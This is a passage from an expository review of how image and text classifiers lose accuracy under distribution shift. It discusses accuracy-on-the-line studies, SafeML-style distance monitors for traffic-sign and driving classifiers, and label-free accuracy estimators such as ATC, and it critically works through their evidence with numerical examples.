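Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves in many dimensions. A classifier that divides the inputs with a flat boundary has a probit accuracy equal to the distance from a class's centre to the boundary, divided by the spread of the inputs. Now suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary, so that movement barely matters. What remains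 is

probit of shifted accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of ordinary accuracy

for every such classifier, as long as the direction of the shift has nothing to do with how the engineers trained it.

This result helps with choosing between models, because the model with the best ordinary score will also be the best on the shifted data. Predicting that model's accuracy on the shifted data is harder, because the slope depends on the shift. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy will have about 87.5% accuracy on the shifted data if α/γ is 0.7, but about 74.5% if α/γ is 0.4. A manufacturer that requires 80% would accept the classifier in the first case and reject it in the second.

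To find the line for a particular shift, engineers need the accuracy of several models on labelled data from that shift. Once they have those data, they can test their own classifier on them directly. The line still lets them predict how later versions will do under the same shift. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line for similar shifts too, but they do not claim it would be the same line.

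It may be possible to estimate accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of networks agree with each other. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023), Baek and colleagues found that this rate of agreement also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and position as the line for accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict accuracy on shifted data, includes this approach. But Liang and colleagues found that it systematically overestimates accuracy when the training data contain spurious correlations, like the one between houses and low speed limits.

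D'Amour's and Miller's findings are compatible because they describe different comparisons. Miller's models range from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour's copies all have nearly the same ordinary score. A line can fit the whole range very well even when models with the same ordinary score differ by several points on changed data. Miller and colleagues report that artificial corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, yet D'Amour's copies varied most on corrupted ImageNet images. An engineer can therefore learn a lot from the ordinary score when choosing between a bad network and a good one, but may learn very little when choosing between two good ones.

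### Where the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues report several exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for detecting tumours, taken from several hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Training on heavily altered images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

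Random noise in CIFAR-10 images was another exception, with an *R*² of only 0.44. Miller's theory suggests why. It predicts a line when the shift preserves how the inputs vary together, apart from their overall scale. Ordinary random noise changes each pixel independently, whereas pixels in real photographs vary together. When the researchers used noise that varied across pixels as the photographs did, *R*² rose to 0.93.

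Models with better ordinary scores sometimes do worse on the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this for Camelyon17, where the shifted data come from a new hospital. The researchers took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds and for ten lengths of time, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they added models they had deliberately trained to rely on different features. It also appeared to some extent in four of five other datasets, without those extra models.

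Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier researchers could have missed these downward trends. In a plot of only the models trained for the full time, with all ten networks together, the trends disappear. The models form a vertical streak, with similar ordinary scores but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Engineers usually stop training when the ordinary score is highest, so where the relation is reversed, they discard the versions that would have done best in use.

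Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Miller had found a nearly perfect line for satellite images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of those images in which the region of the world was a spurious clue to the label. They also corrupted the training labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker for models that had not fitted all the wrong labels.

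The likely reason is that a model can fit a wrongly labelled picture only by using an irrelevant detail that sets the picture apart. Relying on such details does little harm on the ordinary test, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers with a flat boundary, under three conditions. The classifier must give at least a minimum weight to each irrelevant feature it uses, the shift must on average push those features towards the wrong answer, and the inputs must not lie too far from the boundary. As the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses grows, its probability of error on an input it used to get right then approaches 100%. Collecting more data can make this worse. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data, because they contained more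 wrong labels to memorise. The simulations used a corruption rate of 0.5, which few manufacturers would accept in their training data, so they are better evidence that a reversal is possible than that it is common.

A change in the mix of subgroups can bend the line into a curve. Suppose that 90% of a manufacturer's pictures show signs by day and 10% at night. Classifier A is right on 98% of the daytime pictures and 30% of the night pictures, and classifier B on 94% and 62%. On the ordinary test, A's accuracy is 91.2% and B's is 90.8%. In a northern winter, when half the pictures are taken at night, A's accuracy falls to 64% and B's to 78%. Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a similar 90-to-10 split and tested them on an even split. The points formed a curve that bent more sharply when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger. Over part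 of the range, models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority. Engineers who know the subgroups can guard against this by measuring accuracy separately for each.

Often nobody knows which subgroups matter. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for them by computer. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of them, it was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain diseases of the lining of the lungs.

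A search through thousands of images for a negative correlation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the chosen images were not merely the hard ones. The reversed subset made up about three quarters of the chest X-rays, about half of a set of online comments and 6% of a set of sketches. Picking the images that looked least like the training data did not find these subsets, because the reversal depends on how features relate to labels. The search needs labels for all the shifted images.

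Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line is so common partly because of researchers' choice of benchmarks. If a spurious correlation is about as helpful in the shifted data as in the training data, a model that exploits it does well on both. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on such a correlation, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line, so a good result on them is weak evidence of robustness to spurious correlations. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks without the line. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but we can't use benchmarks chosen this way to estimate how often harmful shifts occur in practice.

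### Do large pretrained models change the picture?

Most engineers now start from a large model already trained on a broad collection of data and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own task. This often helps. For example, the BiT copies in the table were far more accurate than the smaller ResNet-50 copies on every shifted test. But the BiT copies still differed from one another much more under most of the shifts than on the ordinary test, and on images with changed contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

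Random choices in pretraining also matter. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar test scores, from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model's associations between jobs and gender correlated with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was at most weakly related to the test score. BERT and BiT are small by 2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how much current models would vary.

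Pretraining can also move models onto a different line. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models followed the usual line on CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, but a different one on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. They suggest that the varied viewpoints in ImageNet may have helped with the new cameras, but would have been less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from above. Pretrained models that they tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning followed yet another line, with a smaller loss of accuracy. An engineer who fitted a line to older networks could therefore misjudge a pretrained one. In the country tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, CLIP had a large advantage over ResNet50 in Poland but none in Germany.

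The chest X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues included models that learn from images and text together, again without fine-tuning. These models showed no reversal. Even on the images chosen to produce one, their correlations were positive, from 0.62 on one dataset to nearly 1 on another. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. If the models had not trained on any of these datasets, the ordinary images were as new to them as the shifted ones, so the comparison does not test a move from familiar to unfamiliar data. But many of the datasets are public, so the models may have trained on all of them, in which case none of the images were new.

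## How does monitoring the distance from the training data work, and what does it show?

An ordinary test ends before deployment, so it can't show how the data will change afterwards. Some engineers therefore keep checking while the classifier is in use. They measure how far recent inputs are from the training data and treat a large distance as a reason for caution. SafeML is one such method, and since 2020 Aslansefat has co-written extensions of it for images, forecasts and quantum computers.

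*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes monitors that detect statistically unusual inputs from monitors that detect inputs that lead to failures. SafeML measures how unusual the inputs are, but engineers use it to decide whether to trust the classifier's outputs. That works only if the unusual inputs are also the ones the classifier gets wrong.

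### From stored data to a decision

In the training phase, engineers train a classifier on labelled data they trust and check its performance. They then store the distribution of every feature for each class. A feature is one measured property of an input, such as the brightness of a single pixel. For the 60 km/h sign, they would store how bright each pixel tends to be across all the training pictures of that sign.

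There are no labels in the application phase, so the monitor uses the classifier's predictions instead. It collects recent inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and computes the distribution of each feature within each group. It then measures the distance between each group and the stored training data for the same class. For example, it compares the pictures classified as 60 km/h signs with the training pictures of 60 km/h signs.

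The system's response depends on a threshold that engineers choose in advance. The system accepts the classifier's outputs if the distance is below the threshold, collects more data and measures again if it is slightly above, and hands over to a person if it is far above. Aslansefat and colleagues suggest that this person could be the driver or, in a car without a steering wheel, somebody in a control centre. They assume that the person has enough time to react, and they acknowledge that a monitor that must first fill a buffer may be too slow for a sudden change.

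### Five values and one distance

SafeML can use several statistical distances. The simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares two samples of a single feature. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of values in a sample that are at or below *x*. The distance *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of *x*:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) in training − *F*(*x*) in use|

Suppose a feature had the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in training and has 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in use.

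| Value of *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training values at or below *x* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of new values at or below *x* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The distance is the largest gap, 0.4. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" for every value above 2.5, which was the correct rule in training. It outputs "positive" for all five new values. If the rule is still correct and the values really have risen, all five outputs are right and accuracy is 100%.

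But a faulty sensor might instead be reading 2 too high. The true values are then still 1 to 5, and two of them belong to the negative class. The classifier labels those two "positive" as well, so its accuracy is 60%. The monitor computes the same distance in both cases because it receives the same numbers. Grouping by predicted class does not help. The positive training values were 3, 4 and 5, the classifier labels all the new values positive, and the distance between these two groups is again 0.4.

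One minus the distance is 0.6, which matches the accuracy with the faulty sensor. The two are related. If a classifier with a cut at *T* used to be perfect, a sensor that reads too high causes an error whenever the true value is at or below *T* and the reading is above it. As long as the true values are distributed as before, the share of such inputs is the gap between the two rows of the table at *T*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest such gap, so it is the highest error rate that this kind of fault could cause, wherever the cut lies. But if the readings are right and the rule has not changed, the error rate is zero at any distance.

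Other distances can't distinguish a faulty sensor from a real rise either, because they are computed from the same two samples. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, which again gives 0.4 here. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, which is 2 here because every value has moved by 2. Subtracting that from one would give an accuracy of −100%, and *SafeML* notes that some distances need a scaling coefficient to estimate accuracy.

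### The argument from the Chernoff bound

*SafeML* bases its use of distances on a classical result, the Chernoff bound. Suppose that inputs come from two classes whose distributions overlap. Even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong in the overlap, because it can only choose the more probable class. At an input *x*, its probability of error is the smaller of *P*(class 1|*x*) and *P*(class 2|*x*). The smaller of two positive numbers *a* and *b* is never more than *a*ˢ*b*¹⁻ˢ, for any *s* between 0 and 1. Applying this to every input and averaging gives

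*P*(error) ≤ *P*(class 1)ˢ *P*(class 2)¹⁻ˢ ∫ *p*(*x*|class 1)ˢ *p*(*x*|class 2)¹⁻ˢ d*x*

The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 if they have no values in common to 1 if they have the same distribution. For two equally common classes, the bound therefore ranges from 0% to 50%, which is the error rate of guessing.

*SafeML* then applies the formula to two versions of the same class, one from the training data and one from the data in use. The result bounds the error in telling old data from new data, rather than the classifier's error. Telling them apart is hardest when nothing has changed, so if we used one minus the bound to estimate the classifier's accuracy, we would get 50% for unchanged data and 100% for data that had changed completely.

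*SafeML* acknowledges that the quantity now measures similarity, but still lists estimates based on it (with *s* = ½) next to the true accuracies. On one dataset, four classifiers had an average accuracy above 98%, but their estimates were about 50%, which is what the formula gives when the old and new data are nearly identical.

The step from this bound to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has a similar problem. For two equally common classes and a cut at *T*, the probability of error is

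*P*(error) = ½ [1 − (*F*₂(*T*) − *F*₁(*T*))]

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the shares of each class at or below the cut. The paper leaves out the ½, but in its version too, a larger gap means fewer errors. In its next equation, the error is approximately equal to the largest gap, so a larger gap means more errors. The paper gives no argument for this reversal.

The Chernoff bound does not support the reversed version, in which errors increase as the data move away from the training data. This version is more plausible for a monitor because most people would expect that pattern, but it rests on an assumption about the shift and the classifier. The standard bound for learning under distribution shift includes a kind of distance, the discrepancy term, but it also includes λ, which nobody can generally estimate without new labels.

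### What the original experiments tested

*SafeML* first tested the distances on artificial datasets with two features and two classes. In one, called XOR, the points fill a square. One class occupies two diagonally opposite quarters and the other class the remaining two, so no straight line separates the classes. For five kinds of classifier, the paper compared the accuracy estimated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance with the true accuracy over ten rounds of cross-validation, each holding back a different part of the data.

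| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | Average true accuracy | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 77.2% | 59.1% | 50.8% |
| Decision tree | 92.8% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.1% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Support vector machine | 93.1% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The estimate correctly ranks the linear classifier last, but it is 18 points above that classifier's average accuracy and 26 points above its lowest. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error here. Two of the other distances gave even higher estimates for the same classifier, 90% and 99%. For the four good classifiers, the estimates are about six points too low and almost identical.

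The paper mentions no change to the held-out data in these experiments, so the splits were presumably random and the old and new points came from the same distribution. The distances could still differ between classifiers because the monitor groups points by predicted class. The linear classifier divides the square with a single line, so its two groups differ from the true classes. The experiments therefore tested whether a distance can reveal mistakes on unchanged data, which a labelled test does better. They did not test what happens after a shift.

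A monitor can miss even ordinary mistakes. In the XOR data, each feature by itself has the same distribution in both classes. A classifier that swapped the two classes would get every point wrong, but a monitor that compares one feature at a time would measure a distance close to zero and estimate an accuracy close to 100%.

On the other artificial datasets, the estimates were again better for good classifiers than for the linear one. For example, on a dataset where a circle separates the classes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was within half a point of the lowest true accuracy for the random forest, but 33 points away for the linear classifier.

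*SafeML* also used CICIDS2017, a labelled collection of simulated network traffic in which Monday's traffic is harmless and the other days include attacks. Wednesday's attacks try to make a server unavailable, and Thursday morning's target websites. For each day tested, the researchers drew 70% of the data at random for training and testing, estimated accuracy on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. On Wednesday's data, the Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best and the Chernoff measure did worst. On Thursday's, the Kuiper, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances did best, although the results varied more from round to round. Because these splits were also random, they did not show how the distances respond to a real change, as training on Wednesday's traffic and testing on Thursday's would have.

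The paper's correlation analysis is also weak evidence about accuracy. It correlates the distances with the class numbers, which are only names for types of traffic, so numbering the types differently would give a different correlation. Another experiment compared a reference set of 1,500 harmless traffic records with later windows of the same size. The distances mostly changed when the type of traffic did, though one type of attack made little difference and another had too few records. This is good evidence that a distance can detect a new kind of traffic, but a classifier trained on all six kinds may still classify them equally well.

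### Chance and sample size

Two small samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance. With five continuous readings in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at least 0.4 occurs about 87% of the time even when nothing has changed. The original version of SafeML did not account for this. Aslansefat and colleagues added a bootstrap test in their 2021 version for traffic signs. The test draws random samples 1,000 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. The monitor then keeps only distances with a *p*-value below 0.05.

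They applied it to images of 30 by 30 pixels, comparing each pixel separately in red, green and blue. They used the test images in place of new data, with a buffer of 15. For the 60 km/h sign, the distances that passed the test came mostly from pixels on the sign, while the unfiltered distances also came from the background. They then estimated accuracy for five of the 43 classes. The Wasserstein distance usually gave the most accurate estimate, but a different distance did better for the crossroads sign. For the "yield" sign, the best estimate came from a Wilson interval, a standard method for calculating a cautious lower limit.

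Using a *p*-value reduces false alarms from chance, but it makes the monitor less sensitive when the buffer is small. When the training sample is large, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has to exceed roughly 1.36/√*n* to be significant at the 5% level, where *n* is the number of new values. For 15 images that is about 0.35, so the monitor would miss a real change that produced a distance of 0.3. For 120 values the limit falls to about 0.12. In very large samples, tiny and harmless differences become significant, such as the one Rabanser and colleagues found between the two standard sets of handwritten digits.

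In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad and colleagues chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to simulate cars with three driving styles that classifiers had to recognise. The safe cars drove 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the moderate ones drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the dangerous ones drove 30% above the limit and ignored all of them. The power analysis gave at most 91 samples. The researchers added a 30% margin and used 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

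A larger buffer makes the measured distance more precise, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the five-value example.

### Where thresholds come from

To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues first measure the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong during development. They use this distance as the starting threshold, then raise it in small steps and count correct and false alarms at each step. Identifying the classifier's mistakes and counting the alarms both require labels.

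On average, misclassified inputs were much farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances were 0.083 for misclassified inputs and 0.019 for correctly classified ones with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and 0.177 and 0.058 with a recurrent neural network on the same task. A threshold of 0.05 would separate correct from incorrect outputs for the first classifier, but would also reject correct outputs for the second. Engineers who replace the classifier therefore have to reset the threshold, even if the roads and sensors stay the same.

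The simulated test was also fairly easy. The researchers counted an alarm as correct if every output in the batch of 120 was wrong, and as false if 80% were right. They gave no figures for batches in between, such as those with half the outputs right, which a safety engineer would presumably also want to catch. For moderate drivers, they found a workable threshold for every distance except Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which *SafeML* had named the most effective overall. For dangerous drivers, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse with every distance. The results were similar in two other simulated towns.

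They also tested traffic signs. Their network made so few mistakes that they left one class of sign out of its training, which lowered its accuracy to 97.5%. For samples above a certain size, a threshold fully separated the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones. But most of the misclassified images showed the missing sign, which the network was bound to get wrong because it could not output that class. A monitor that detects unseen classes is useful, and a car that crosses a border may need one. However, this result does not carry over to snow or fog, where a network may still classify unfamiliar images correctly.

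### Fitting a curve with labelled, shifted data

A distance threshold sorts batches into trusted and untrusted ones. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced the threshold with a curve that converts each distance into an expected error rate. They added artificial fog and frost to labelled images of traffic signs, which lowered a network's accuracy from 99.6% on clean images to about 64%. They then mixed correctly and incorrectly classified images into batches with accuracies from 0% to 100%, measured each batch's distance from the training data, and fitted the curve of error against distance.

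They then tested the curve on new batches of 50 images and rejected every batch with an expected error rate above 50%. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the same two corruptions, fog and frost, they rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one bad batch. When they replaced the fog with snow, they rejected 14 batches, seven of them wrongly, and missed three bad ones. With two kinds of blur that they had not used to fit the curve, they rejected 13 batches, five of them wrongly, and missed none. These numbers are small, but the curve produced false alarms only in the two new conditions.

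The researchers also compared the curve with fixed thresholds, this time trying to reject batches with an accuracy below 60%. All the batches had fog and frost. Using the curve with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, they rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. With the threshold from *Keep your Distance*, which they had set by leaving out a class of sign, they rejected 89 batches, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97 bad ones. After they retuned the threshold, they rejected nothing and missed 104. One fixed threshold, for the Wasserstein distance, missed no bad batches, but 353 of its 517 rejections were wrong. The total number of bad batches differs between methods, although the batches should have been the same, so only the large differences are informative. These still show that a threshold that works for one kind of shift can be almost useless for another.

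In *StaDRe and StaDRo*, Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) use a similar curve for forecasts of share prices. They choose the largest acceptable forecasting error and find the distance at which the curve reaches it. They call the model robust for any period whose distance from the training data is smaller. For Google shares, with an error limit of 500, the limit on the Wasserstein distance was about 1,625. The error was below 300 in all eight periods with smaller distances, and ranged from 620 to 1,287 in the three periods with larger distances.

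These results may overstate how well the method works in use. Akram and colleagues fitted the curve to labelled validation data, and the periods they report also come from the validation data. They also left out shares whose prices showed no shift. For the bank JP Morgan, the model's label was right for every period, but the error did not always rise with distance. It was 7.2 in a period with a distance of 67 and 3.3 in a period with a distance of 79. An engineer with a stricter error limit of 5 would have had to reject the nearer period and accept the farther one, which no limit on distance can do.

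### The extensions of 2025

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML as one input to a risk model for a column of automated vehicles. The monitor compares the colours of each individual picture of a sign with those of the training pictures of the predicted class. It classifies the picture as unreliable if the comparison gives a *p*-value of 0.01 or less for any of the three colour channels.

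The researchers concentrated on pictures their network had misclassified. In a table of ten cases, the monitor flagged all six wrong outputs and two of the four right ones. The researchers consider these false alarms acceptable because the vehicles then fall back on a more cautious mode. Ten selected cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when a classifier is usually right. Suppose a network is right on 980 of 1,000 signs, and a monitor flags all 20 errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The monitor then raises 118 alarms, 98 of them false.

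Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, adapted the idea to classifiers that run on quantum computers, which they simulated on ordinary ones. Their method measures the distance between a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so it needs labels and cannot by itself judge accuracy in the application phase. Over four datasets, the best of their measures had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, which they describe as moderate and not statistically significant. Larger distances tended to go with higher accuracy, whereas in the original SafeML they are supposed to indicate lower accuracy. Because the two kinds of distance compare different things, this result neither contradicts nor supports the earlier ones.

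### When a classifier withstands the change

The main limitation, which *SafeML* acknowledges, is that a classifier may be robust to a shift. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment with photographs of objects, for instance, a distance monitor would probably have raised an alarm although accuracy did not suffer. In such a case, a car with this kind of monitor would hand control to its driver unnecessarily. If this happens often, drivers may start to ignore the alarms.

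The same inputs can also lower one classifier's accuracy without affecting another's. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the Polish signs were equally far from the rest of the collection whichever model classified them, but CLIP did much better on them than ResNet50. Because of underspecification, this can happen even with networks that differ only in their random seed. Grouping the inputs by predicted class makes the distance depend partly on the classifier, but a classifier can be completely wrong and still produce groups that look normal, as happened with the XOR data.

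*SafeML* adds that, where a classifier is robust, the distances could further confirm its robustness and contribute to a case for certification. This can work if engineers first measure accuracy with labels. For example, they might test a sign classifier in artificial fog, measure a distance of 0.4 from the training data, and find that 97% of its outputs are correct. The distance then describes how large a change the classifier withstood. Without the labelled count, they could not tell whether the classifier works in fog, because the distance could also be 0.4 for one that fails.

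A labelled test of this kind also helps engineers interpret the monitor's readings during use. If the manufacturer requires 95% accuracy, a distance of 0.3 in fog is now a reason to continue driving, whereas before the test it might have been a reason to stop. The engineers still need evidence that fog caused the distance, perhaps from a weather report or a humidity sensor. If new drawings on the signs caused it, the test in fog does not show how accurate the classifier is.

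SafeML's *Frequently asked questions* state that a small distance does not by itself establish correctness, robustness or safety, and its *Python quick start* warns that a distance is not a calibrated probability of failure. According to the documentation, engineers should choose the threshold by counting false alarms and missed shifts in representative validation scenarios. It would be better to count missed losses of accuracy than missed shifts, because a threshold that catches every shift may still stop the car for many shifts that don't reduce accuracy.

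Even a curve fitted to labelled data covers only the distances that occurred in those data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* assigns an expected error rate of 100% to any distance above the largest one in the calibration data. That is usually too pessimistic, but it is a reasonable default where nobody has tested the classifier. The paper assigns an expected error rate of zero to any distance below the smallest one, which is much harder to defend because a small distance doesn't guarantee correct classification. For example, a German car that reads British speed limits as kilometres per hour could be wrong about nearly all of them while the distance stayed close to zero.

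## How reliable are estimates and bounds of accuracy made without labels?

A statistical distance measures how unusual the inputs are, but engineers still have to convert it into an estimate of accuracy. Other methods use classifiers' outputs on the new, unlabelled inputs. Some use the classifier's confidence, because a classifier is often less confident when it is wrong. Some count how often the classifier disagrees with a second one. Others estimate how large the error could plausibly be by training a critic, a classifier that agrees with the original one on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data.

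All of these methods rely on an assumption about the shift, since unlabelled data alone do not determine accuracy. Users need to know how often the assumption holds and whether they will get any warning when it doesn't.

### Estimates from confidence

A neural network assigns a probability to each class and outputs the most probable class. The probability of that class is the network's confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs, so an average of 0.9 over 1,000 pictures gives an estimate of 90%. This works if the network is calibrated on the new data, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Engineers can calibrate a network on old labelled data, but the calibration often does not hold on new data. Zang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*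 (2026) that networks tend to become overconfident after a shift, so their average confidence is higher than their accuracy.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, uses a classifier's confidence only to divide pictures into two groups. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation pictures. Engineers set the confidence threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it, the same number the classifier got wrong. If 250 of 1,000 new pictures fall below that threshold, ATC estimates that the classifier is 75% accurate on the new pictures.

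The estimate is exact whenever the number of correct outputs below the threshold equals the number of wrong outputs above it, so the pictures below the threshold do not have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

| Out of 1,000 pictures | Validation | In use, if the balance holds | In use, with confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 60 | 150 | 150 |
| Below the threshold, right | 40 | 100 | 100 |
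| Above the threshold, wrong | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| Above the threshold, right | 860 | 650 | 450 |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% | 55% |

The right-hand column could describe a car that has crossed into Austria, if its network confidently mistakes the new drawings for other signs. The engineers can count only the 250 pictures below the threshold, and that number is the same in both cases.

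Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets. On natural shifts of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, they were off by 3.9 points, compared with 11.9. (In both comparisons, the researchers first calibrated the networks on old data.)

The results were worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as breeds in the class "dog" that were not in the training data. On four datasets of this kind, ATC was off by between 6.6 and 18.3 points on average, but it still did better than every other method in the comparison.

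The researchers also tried to correct a rival method, difference of confidences, which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, the estimate is 80%. They fitted the correction on labelled shifted images of familiar subgroups, then applied it to unfamiliar ones. On one dataset this reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC was off by only 10.2 without any correction. Labelled data from one shift helped only partly with another, as with the distance curve that Farhad and colleagues fitted to fog and frost.

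### Why a fixed threshold sometimes works

Perhaps surprisingly, ATC's threshold can work on new data even though it is chosen on old data. Garg and colleagues explain this with a simple case that has two features, one that always points to the right class and a spurious one that does so only some of the time. They proved that in this case ATC remains exact however often the spurious feature misleads the classifier.

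Suppose the strength of the reliable feature is spread evenly between 1 and 11, the spurious feature always has a strength of 5, and the classifier labels pictures by their sum. When the two features conflict, the classifier is wrong if the reliable one is weaker than 5, which happens in 40% of conflicts. Its confidence then depends on the difference between the two strengths, which is less than 2 when the reliable feature is between 3 and 7, also 40% of conflicts. When the features point the same way, their combined strength is at least 6. The number of pictures below a confidence threshold of 2 therefore equals the number of errors, and if conflicts become more common, both numbers rise by the same amount.

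The balance fails if the reliable feature gets weaker, as it might in fog. If its strength is now spread between 1 and 6, the classifier is wrong in 80% of conflicts, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. If half the pictures contain conflicts, accuracy is 60% but the estimate is 70%. Garg and colleagues note that narrowing the range in this way leads ATC to overestimate accuracy.

### Estimates from agreement

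The simplest agreement method trains two networks on the same data with different random seeds and uses the share of new inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. It misses the inputs on which both networks make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 200 of 1,000 pictures, and they give the same wrong answer on 150 of them. Each is also wrong on 50 pictures that the other gets right, so they disagree on 100. The estimated error rate is 10%, half the true rate of 20%.

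Zang and colleagues point out that such shared errors are likely when networks have the same data, architecture and training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 are an example. The agreement method, which uses how often two copies disagree, would have estimated their accuracy about right on ordinary test images, but on ObjectNet it would have estimated 49% when their actual accuracy was 26%.

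In Garg and colleagues' tests, this method was off by 4.8 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, but by 17.9 on Amazon product reviews and 24.4 on handwritten digits. ATC was off by 2.9, 1.6 and 3.5 points on the same data.

### Where the estimates stop working

*ODP-Bench*, released in October 2025, compares 10 methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each method and dataset, it calculates the rank correlation between the method's scores for the models and their true accuracy, which runs from 1 if the two rank the models in the same order to −1 if the order is reversed. It calls a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

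The table gives the correlations for ATC, for an agreement method that uses many models, and for Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), which compares the mix of classes in the model's outputs with the mix in the old labels.

| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
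| FMoW, satellite images from new times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| TerraInc, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
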